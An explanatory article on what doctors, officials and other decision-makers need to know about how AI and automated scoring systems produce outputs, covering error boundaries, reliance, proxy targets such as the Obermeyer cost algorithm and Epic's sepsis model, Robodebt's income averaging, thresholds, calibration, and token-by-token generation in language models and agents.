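# What decision-makers need to understand about how an AI system produces its outputs

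## How does knowing that AI makes mistakes differ from knowing how a system produces its outputs?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in information, such as a patient's record or a typed question, and produces an output, such as a score, a label, a passage of text or an action on a computer. Doctors, judges, loan officers and office workers now act on these outputs, and most people know that they are often right and sometimes wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have spent decades studying the harder question of what else people must know about a machine to use it well, and whether that includes some understanding of how it turns inputs into outputs.

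A decision-maker is anyone who acts on an AI output in a case, supervises the people who do, or decides whether and how a system is adopted. Suppose a hospital has a tool that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. The doctor who discharges a patient acts on the tool's prediction, the head of department supervises how doctors use the predictions, and the board decided to buy the tool. Regulators are in the same group as the board because they also set the terms for thousands of cases at once, often before anyone has seen how the tool performs in that hospital.

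Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) observe in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that doctors, judges and loan officers mainly want the right answer to the case in front of them, while auditors want to know whether a system's predictions and errors conform to the law. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) add in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that executives must sign off on a system, and someone must then justify its results to shareholders and regulators. Analysts could do this for a simple statistical formula by showing that it looked reasonable and fair, but they cannot do it for deep neural networks, whose many internal settings are learned from data and have no obvious meaning individually.

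### What most people already know

General awareness means knowing that AI systems are in use and sometimes make mistakes, without knowing how or when a particular system makes them. This awareness is now common in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 96% of adults had heard or read at least a little about AI by February 2026, up from 85% in 2022. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 74% knew an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounded definitive.

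Far fewer know how a chatbot produces its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Only 28% picked the statement that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from learned patterns, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, at 27%. The database answer is somewhat understandable, since some chatbots search the web before they reply, but even then the chatbot composes the reply and can still make things up.

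Someone who knows only that AI makes mistakes cannot tell which answers are wrong. They could check every answer, but in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August 2026, only 20% of US adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Without checking, they can only treat good and bad outputs with the same suspicion.

### Mental models and working models

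A working model is a person's picture of how a particular system turns inputs into outputs, good enough to predict where it will fail. The idea comes from the psychological concept of a mental model. Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality. According to the summary of his proposal in *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), the mind runs these models faster than real time, so a person can anticipate what will happen and choose how to act.

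A model can predict well without looking like the thing it models. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts that looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea but has the same relation of inputs to outputs as the tides. Craik did ask for more than matching outputs, though. *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model* quotes him as writing that a model "works in the same way as the process it parallels". People still disagree about how closely an AI user's model of the system needs to match the way the system works.

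In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described watching experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One wrote partial results on paper for fear of wiping the memory. Most had used several different calculators and mixed up their features. Norman concluded that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have very little ability to "run" them in their heads. He still held that a mental model has to work but need not be technically accurate, because its purpose is to help a person understand and anticipate what the system will do.

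Pressing CLEAR three times was a sensible habit, because people didn't have to remember which calculator they were holding and an extra press did no harm. The equivalent habit with AI, doubting every output a little, does have a downside, because each needless override risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

People with little experience of a system understand it by comparing it to something familiar, and with AI that is often a human. Interviewees in *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), lacked words for how chatbots produce language, so they used "thinking" and "reading". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites evidence that people also infer what an AI knows from what they know themselves. Someone who does this will expect the system to fail on questions that people find hard, and may be unprepared when it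 fails on an easy one.

Researchers also use the term "mental model" loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, criticize their colleagues for using it interchangeably with "folk theory" and "sensemaking", and for measuring mental models by interviews, drawings, rating scales or prediction tests, each with its own assumptions. Two experiments that both report "better mental models" may therefore have measured different things. Of these methods, the prediction test comes closest to measuring a working model, because the person has to say what the system will do.

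### How to use it, how it works, where it fails

Functional knowledge is knowing what a system does and how to use it. Structural knowledge also includes knowing how the system works inside. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, took this distinction from earlier work on music recommenders and applied it to an AI writing assistant. One group of participants saw a video on how to use the assistant, and another saw a video that also explained how it works.

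Functional knowledge may be enough when a system works normally. UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* recommend functional models for everyday use and structural ones for breakdowns, and warn that a structural model is difficult to acquire from use alone. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report of the US National Research Council, describes users of one university computer who printed files by typing a long, nearly nonsensical string of commands that they had memorised. They had no idea what the string did, so if it failed they had no basis for working out why.

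Neither kind of knowledge is the same as knowing the error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it formally. If *x* is an input and *h(x)* is the system's output for it, the error boundary is a function *f* that assigns "true" to the pair when the output is the correct action and "false" when it is not:

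*f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {T, F}

They warn against confusing this with the decision boundary, which divides the cases the system labels one way from those it labels another. Their own example is a readmission tool like the hospital's, and their hypothetical version of it gives wrong recommendations for older patients with high blood pressure. Filled out a little, the example shows how the kinds of knowledge differ:

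| Kind of knowledge | What the doctor knows about the tool |
|---|---|
| General awareness | It is sometimes wrong. |
| Functional knowledge | It predicts who will be back within 30 days, and the doctor can use the prediction to offer a place in a special outpatient programme. |
| Structural knowledge | It also computes the prediction from the electronic record alone, so nothing missing from the record can affect the result. |
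| Knowledge of the error boundary | It is often wrong about older patients with high blood pressure. |

A doctor can have any of the first three without being able to infer the error boundary from it, and can know the error boundary well without the structural knowledge. Bansal and colleagues built a game in which the error boundary was the only thing to know. As objects passed along an assembly line, an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective, and players chose whether to accept its verdict. The researchers generated Marvin's decision rule at random, so players gained nothing by asking why it gave a verdict. They could learn when it was wrong only from feedback. One player first believed that Marvin failed only on small red circles, but eventually worked out that it failed on small circles of any colour. That player made far more wrong decisions before round 45 than after it.

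The reverse case, structural knowledge without the error boundary, is less obvious, and Chen and colleagues give the clearest account of it. They separate the right answer for an input, *f(X)*, from the system's prediction, *g(X)*. (Their *f* is the truth about the case, where Bansal and colleagues use the letter for the error boundary.) An error is any case where the two differ:

*z(X)* = 1 if *f(X)* ≠ *g(X)*, and 0 otherwise

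A doctor who understands *g* perfectly and can predict every output still cannot pick out the wrong ones without some independent idea of *f*, which here means some knowledge of medicine. Chen and colleagues derive the general result that explaining a system can improve people's understanding of its predictions, but can improve their understanding of its errors only if they bring intuitions about the task.

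*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) takes a different position. It accepts that users need to know the error boundary but argues that they also need to know the internal process, including which inputs counted most, to determine whether the system has erred. The two positions are compatible. Bansal and colleagues mention that a doctor may know whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine, while the electronic record may not contain this information. If the doctor knows both that the tool uses only the record and that patients who skip their medicine may well return, the doctor can expect the tool to underrate the risk for those patients, a prediction that neither fact supports alone.

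### Relying on an output, and what it is worth to know where errors fall

Reliance is the degree to which a system's output determines what a person does. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. One way to fail at this is automation bias, which means following an output that is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a nurse does not check on a patient because the monitor is silent. Another is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an output even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a paper on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), treats recognising errors as a significant part of a user's mental model because users who cannot recognise errors cannot tell which advice to accept.

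Some invented figures show how much this matters. An AI is right in 90% of cases overall. Four-fifths of the cases are routine, and there it is right 98% of the time; the other fifth are unusual, and there it is right 58% of the time. A person working alone is right in 80% of cases of either kind. Out of 1,000 cases, the results are:

| What the person does | Right decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
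| Accepts every output | 900 | 90% |
| Knows only that "AI errs", and overrides a random fifth | 880 | 88% |
| Knows where it errs, and overrides the unusual fifth | 944 | 94.4% |
| Has the wrong idea of where it errs, and overrides a fifth, all routine | 864 | 86.4% |

Overriding the AI changes the chance of a correct decision by the person's accuracy minus the AI's. That is a loss of 10 percentage points in a random case (80 − 90), a gain of 22 in an unusual case (80 − 58), and a loss of 18 in a routine case (80 − 98). If the person overrides one-fifth of all cases, overall accuracy moves from 90% to 88% when those cases are chosen at random, 94.4% when they are all unusual, and 86.4% when they are all routine. General awareness that the AI makes mistakes therefore makes decisions worse than blind acceptance would if it leads to random overrides, and being confidently wrong about where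 the AI makes mistakes makes them worse still.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) develops the point that the person's own ability matters as much as the AI's. If the person were right in only 55% of the unusual cases, overriding the AI in those cases would lose three points per case. The best policy would then be to accept all of the AI's outputs, however well the person knew its weak spot. In the example, the person is right 80% of the time in all cases, which is generous, since cases that are unusual for the system may well be hard for people too.

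An error rate also counts every error alike, but the game Bansal and colleagues used did not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict from Marvin, the game's AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for doing the task themselves. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting makes money on average only if 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must exceed 80%. The larger the penalty for accepting an error, the surer a person has to be before accepting.

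Whether reliance is appropriate can also depend on whether we judge single decisions or the whole policy. The AI is right in 116 of the 200 unusual cases, so a person who overrides all 200 rejects 116 correct outputs. Each of those rejections looks like algorithm aversion on its own, but overriding all 200 is the best policy available to someone who can only tell unusual cases from routine ones. Someone who could spot all 100 wrong outputs individually and decided 80% of those cases correctly would reach 98% accuracy overall. This is seldom possible, because real error boundaries are often complicated and partly random. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* cites findings that people's understanding of an AI's behaviour gets worse as its error boundaries become more complicated and random.

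### Does knowing the process add anything?

The person in the example didn't need to know how the AI works to reach 94.4%. A list of past results, sorted into routine and unusual cases, would have been enough. The recurring question in this subject is therefore whether knowing how a system produces its outputs adds anything to knowing where its errors occur.

The main reason to think so is that knowing the process may help people predict errors in cases nobody has yet seen. A list of past results covers only the kinds of case that have already come up. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* defines a mental model by the ability to go beyond such cases: a person can "run" it on trial inputs, work out what to do in a new task, and explain why an action had the result it did. Suppose the hospital changes its record-keeping and one field that the tool uses is now often blank. The list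 of past errors doesn't cover this change, but a doctor or supervisor who knows that the tool depends on that field can expect trouble from the first day. Adopters stand to gain most from this knowledge, since they may have to choose before any local results exist.

Sanchez and colleagues give an example from current practice. Programmers who use the version-control tool Git keep a file called .gitignore, which lists the files Git should leave out of its records. A programmer may assume that an AI coding agent cannot read those files either, and so may unknowingly send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company. To avoid this, the programmer needs to know what the agent takes in. The agent's success rate on programming tasks would not help, because its code may be perfectly good even if it reads those files.

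The main doubt is that people may feel they understand the system and check its outputs less. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand the world in more detail and depth than they do. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz later questioned part of this. Participants judged their own understanding more accurately when directed to consider a thing's physical mechanism instead of its purpose. This suggests that some of the illusion comes from mistaking knowledge of what a thing is for with knowledge of how it works, which is easy to do with a tool one uses every day.

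Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but respondents averaged 48% correct when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, yet their average score was 49%. The survey cannot show that using AI caused their greater confidence.

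Even a correct understanding of how a system produces its outputs could do harm if it made people less watchful. Rismani and colleagues call this overtrust, a confidence in one's understanding that leads to more reliance on the system than is warranted. Experiments on system-specific knowledge can test for it. In the worked example, if a person who understands the AI well stops overriding it in the unusual cases for that reason, their result falls from 94.4% back to 90%, the same as for someone who accepts every output.

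## What must be known about a system that scores or classifies?

A scoring system turns facts about a case into a number, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A classifier turns them into a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", usually by calculating a score and comparing it with a cut-off. To understand either kind of system, decision-makers need to know what the developers built it to predict, which data it learned from, which inputs it uses, how it combines them, who set the cut-off, and what the resulting number means. They can learn all of this without reading any code. Someone who doesn't know one of these things tends to make a particular kind of mistake, even if they know the others.

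### What the system predicts

Developers can only train a system to predict something that appears in their data. The data often doesn't include what users care about, so developers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A decision-maker who doesn't know about the proxy will mistake the score for an estimate of what users care about.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs in the next year. In the health system studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified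 for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

A tool that accurately predicts the cost of patients' care will rank Black patients too low on need. Cost is a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker people usually receive more care, but Black patients in the study cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The reasons probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. At the 97th percentile of the tool's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

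The developers had left race out of the inputs, and a check of the tool's accuracy on cost would have found little wrong, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it compared ten widely used tools, including this one. Such a test cannot show that cost is a poor proxy, because it treats cost as the right answer.

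To see the problem in advance, someone had to know both that the tool predicted cost and that less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. Health researchers had known the second fact for at least two decades. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is conjecture, because Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure what the doctors knew, but they did find that the doctors corrected very little of the problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

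The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
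| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three are defensible, and the choice between them can nearly double the share of Black patients. A hospital board can make that choice without understanding the statistics, as long as it knows there is a choice to make.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's regulators told the company to stop using the tool or produce evidence against the findings.

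A target can also be wrong in its timing. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and hospitals want to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, explained its weakness in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The developers counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. They had therefore trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, when doctors wanted to hear about the cases they were missing.

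*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

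They also measured how well the model ranked patients, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

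A later test supports Singh's explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that when another team counted only the scores from before treatment began, the first model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis had come from patients whom doctors were already treating. Dutta and colleagues themselves tested a newer version. The same scores gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three official definitions of sepsis, so the model's accuracy can't be stated without saying which definition was used.

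### Which data it learned from

A system learns patterns from records, and those patterns may not hold for other people or in other places. Decision-makers need to know where the records came from to judge whether the vendor's accuracy figure applies locally. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes SCORE2, a European score for the ten-year risk of heart disease, whose developers adjusted it to the average risk in each of four regions of Europe. In the Netherlands, it does worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. Because the score is matched to a regional average, it may misjudge people whose risk is far from that average.

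Performance can also vary between hospitals, more for some tools than for others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first Epic model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. By contrast, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that Duke Health's Sepsis Watch maintained its performance at the emergency departments of a community health system.

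In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. The study cannot show how much of this improvement came from local retraining, because no site used the new version without it.

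More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. A doctor who has read about "the Epic sepsis model" needs to know which version the hospital runs, because the 2021 results are of little use for judging the second version and the 2026 results would overstate how well the first performs. Epic made a similar point in a statement to the journalist Anuja Vaidya, objecting that a recent review had drawn mostly on its first-generation models, but it agreed with the review that hospitals should test such tools locally.

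### Which inputs it uses and which it lacks

A decision-maker who doesn't know the inputs cannot tell when they have information that the system lacks. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's second version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. It does not use doctors' free-text notes. If a doctor has written in the notes that a patient seems confused and may have an infection, a low score is not a reason to drop that suspicion.

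Missing inputs are harder to notice. The second version gives unstable scores during a patient's first hour unless the result of a complete blood count is available, so Epic advises disregarding those scores. When Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice, they excluded between 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a usable score. A nurse who doesn't know this may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If supervisors are aware of the problem, they can get blood tests done sooner or tell staff to ignore the score until the result arrives.

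Blank fields can also affect the score itself. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the model treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as if the patient were breathing room air. That is usually a sensible guess. But if a nurse puts a patient on oxygen and forgets to record it, the model will treat a normal oxygen reading as one the patient reached without added oxygen, and may underrate the risk.

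The data a system receives can be inaccurate. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that this has produced systematic racial bias in the readings. Any model that uses those readings inherits the error, however well its developers trained it.

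### How inputs become a score

Epic's first version was a form of logistic regression. This method multiplies each input *x* by a fixed weight *b*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Anyone who has the first version's weights can tell what changing any one input would do. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. The effect of one input depends on the others, so no single weight describes it. The second version still outperformed the first on every measure at all four health systems. A method that is easier to interpret is not necessarily more accurate, and few doctors could have used the first version's weights anyway.

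Knowing what the calculation assumes helps more. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows this well because it used a simple automated rule rather than AI. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used the rule to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the department had a yearly figure from tax records, which the rule spread evenly over the 26 fortnights.

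Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. Averaging the yearly total of A$26,000 assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The person correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, but the rule counts A$13,000 as undeclared income in that period and produces a false debt.

The same rule makes no error for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Anyone who understood the averaging could therefore have predicted, before the department sent any letters, who would receive false debts.

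Ignorance of the method does not explain why the scheme went ahead, though. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, examined what officials had known. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how, in 2014, an assistant director at the department worried that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director shared the worry but felt pressed for time.

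In November 2014 lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, in the legal magazine LSJ, reports that the commission found no evidence that Social Services passed on this advice at the time. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. But the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

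*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. By then, SBS reports, the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people. Robodebt is strong evidence that understanding how a process works lets people predict its errors. It is weaker evidence that more knowledge would have prevented the harm, because the scheme ran for more than four years even though some officials had serious doubts from the start.

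### Who set the threshold, and how often a flag is right

Most scores lead to action only above a threshold. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

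Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are fraud. An investigator who has heard that the system catches 90% of fraud may treat a flagged customer as almost certainly guilty. This ignores the base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome, which here is 1%. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the system catches and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, then:

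share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With a base rate of 10% instead of 1%, the same system's flags would be right 67% of the time. The formula also accounts for the low figures in the sepsis studies. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the second version to catch 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, it wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the visits they analysed, so only 13% of alerts were right, even though the model ranked patients fairly well.

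A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more true cases. Suppose a stricter setting catches 70 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flags 99 honest claims, or 1% of them. Then 41% of flags are right, but 30 frauds get through instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on what the insurer does with a flag. If each flag leads to a $100 review and each missed fraud costs $5,000, the insurer spends $58,500 on reviews to save $450,000 with the looser setting, and $16,900 to save $350,000 with the stricter one. The looser setting comes out $58,400 ahead. But if a flag leads straight to a refusal, the looser setting means refusing 495 honest customers, which few people would defend.

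Setting the threshold therefore means deciding which errors to accept, and the people who act on the flags should know who made that decision. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that each organisation chooses the score at which alerts appear. The studies of the sepsis model's first version pooled in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. Two hospitals with identical software may therefore raise alerts for different patients, and a doctor who moves between them can misread both an alert and the lack of one.

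### What the number means

Epic's sepsis scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their hospitals, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was only 9. Of the patients who reached it, 11.4% had sepsis under the definition used in training, about four times the average of 2.9%. The share of correct alerts never passed 50% at any threshold. A doctor who reads the scores as percentages will overestimate the danger at 60, and will miss patients at elevated risk if they dismiss a 9 as negligible.

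A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% turn out to have the condition. A system can rank patients correctly without being calibrated. If three patients have true risks of 2%, 10% and 30%, and a system gives them scores of 4%, 20% and 60%, the order is right but every risk is doubled. The AUROC would not detect this error because it depends only on the order. Ranking is enough for a hospital that has ten places in a programme and wants the ten patients most at risk. A doctor who must decide whether one patient's risk justifies a treatment with side effects also needs calibration.

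Calibration can also vary from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. A patient with a score of 30 would be well above the threshold at Michigan but below it at Emory.

Individual doctors can hardly discover any of this themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge calibration across a population. Someone who supervises the system has to collect the results and share them with clinicians, who also need to know what outcome the score is calibrated to. The care-management tool, for example, was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

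### What users ask for

Doctors ask about much of this unprompted before adopting a diagnostic assistant. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, about an assistant for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know what data developers had trained it on, whether it had information that they lacked, and whether the screen displayed everything it used. They asked which features it could pick up, such as colours, shapes or the relationship between glands and the surrounding tissue. They also asked what it found difficult, where it was too sensitive, and whether it leaned a certain way compared with colleagues. The last question is a practical one about thresholds, since a pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to call borderline samples cancer can allow for it. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter,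 lists matching questions but describes the doctors as radiologists.

The chapter's list has no question about what the developers had counted as the right answer, although that was the source of the trouble with both the care-management tool and the first sepsis model. People can only ask about problems that occur to them, so their questions are an incomplete guide to what they need. With the target added, a decision-maker who has a working model of a scoring system can say:

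- what it predicts, and how that differs from what they care about
- whose records it learned from, and which version is in use
- which inputs it uses, what it lacks, and what happens when a field is blank
- what its calculation assumes about the cases
- where the threshold is, who set it, and which errors they accepted
- how often a flag is right at the local base rate
- whether the score is a probability, and of what

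## What must be known about a language model or an AI agent?

A language model also calculates scores, but for possible continuations of a text, and it repeats the calculation for every word or piece of a word it writes. A 300-word reply takes several hundred such calculations, none of which checks whether the reply is true. To predict where the system will fail, a decision-maker needs to know what text the model received, how it turned that text into a reply, and what its developers rewarded in training. An AI agent is a language model whose outputs include commands that other software carries out, so anyone who uses or supervises an agent also needs to know what it can read and do.

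### What the model receives

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before the model produces any, software assembles one long text called the context. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how much parental leave they can take. The context might contain:

- hidden instructions from the company, for example to answer briefly and follow the staff handbook
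- the conversation so far, including the question
- pages that a search of the handbook turned up
- results from other tools, such as the employee's start date from the personnel database

The employee may see only the conversation. If the search turned up an old edition of the handbook, the model can copy the figure accurately and still give the wrong answer. If the search turned up nothing, the model can still produce a figure from patterns it learned in training, and the answer may look the same as one taken from the handbook.

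An employee can check a fact that the model retrieved by opening the page it came from. A fact that the model recalls from training has no such page, because training adjusts the model's internal numbers and doesn't give it documents to consult. Asking the model where a figure came from is useful only if the answer leads to a document the employee can open, because the model can produce a plausible reference the same way it produced the figure.

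GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts a million tokens of context, or about 1,500 A4 pages, according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a profile by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. A long job can fill even that much context. OpenAI explains in its announcement that its coding agent, Codex, used to replace a full context with a summary, which could leave out why an earlier repair had failed. With Astra, Codex can keep notes and search the earlier text. Someone who gives an agent a condition at the start of a long job should still check that the agent is following it near the end.

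### One token at a time

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In practice, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z* for how well it would continue the context. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + … + e^(*zₙ*/*T*))

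*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the system favours high-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three terms in the formula are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula doubles each score first.

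| Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 87% |
| 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 0 | 9% | 2% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

If the three tokens are three possible months for someone's birthday, two people who ask the same question at a temperature of 1 will get the same month about 51% of the time. At 0.5, this rises to about 77%. The lower temperature makes the answers more uniform but not more accurate. If the right month is the one with a score of 1, its chance of appearing falls from 24% to 12%.

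A user who understands this loop should expect answers to vary between tries and to depend on how a question is worded, since the wording is part of the context and can change every score. They should also expect false statements to be as fluent as true ones. The training text contains many sentences about birthdays, but it may contain a particular person's birthday once or not at all, so the model can write a fluent sentence with the wrong date. Once the model has drawn a wrong date or name, the error becomes part of the context and influences everything after it.

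Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. This text also becomes part of the context, so the answer can build on it, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

An agent runs the same loop, except that some of its outputs are commands, such as to search the web, change a file or send an email. Software carries out each command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole job succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), unless the agent catches some of its mistakes.

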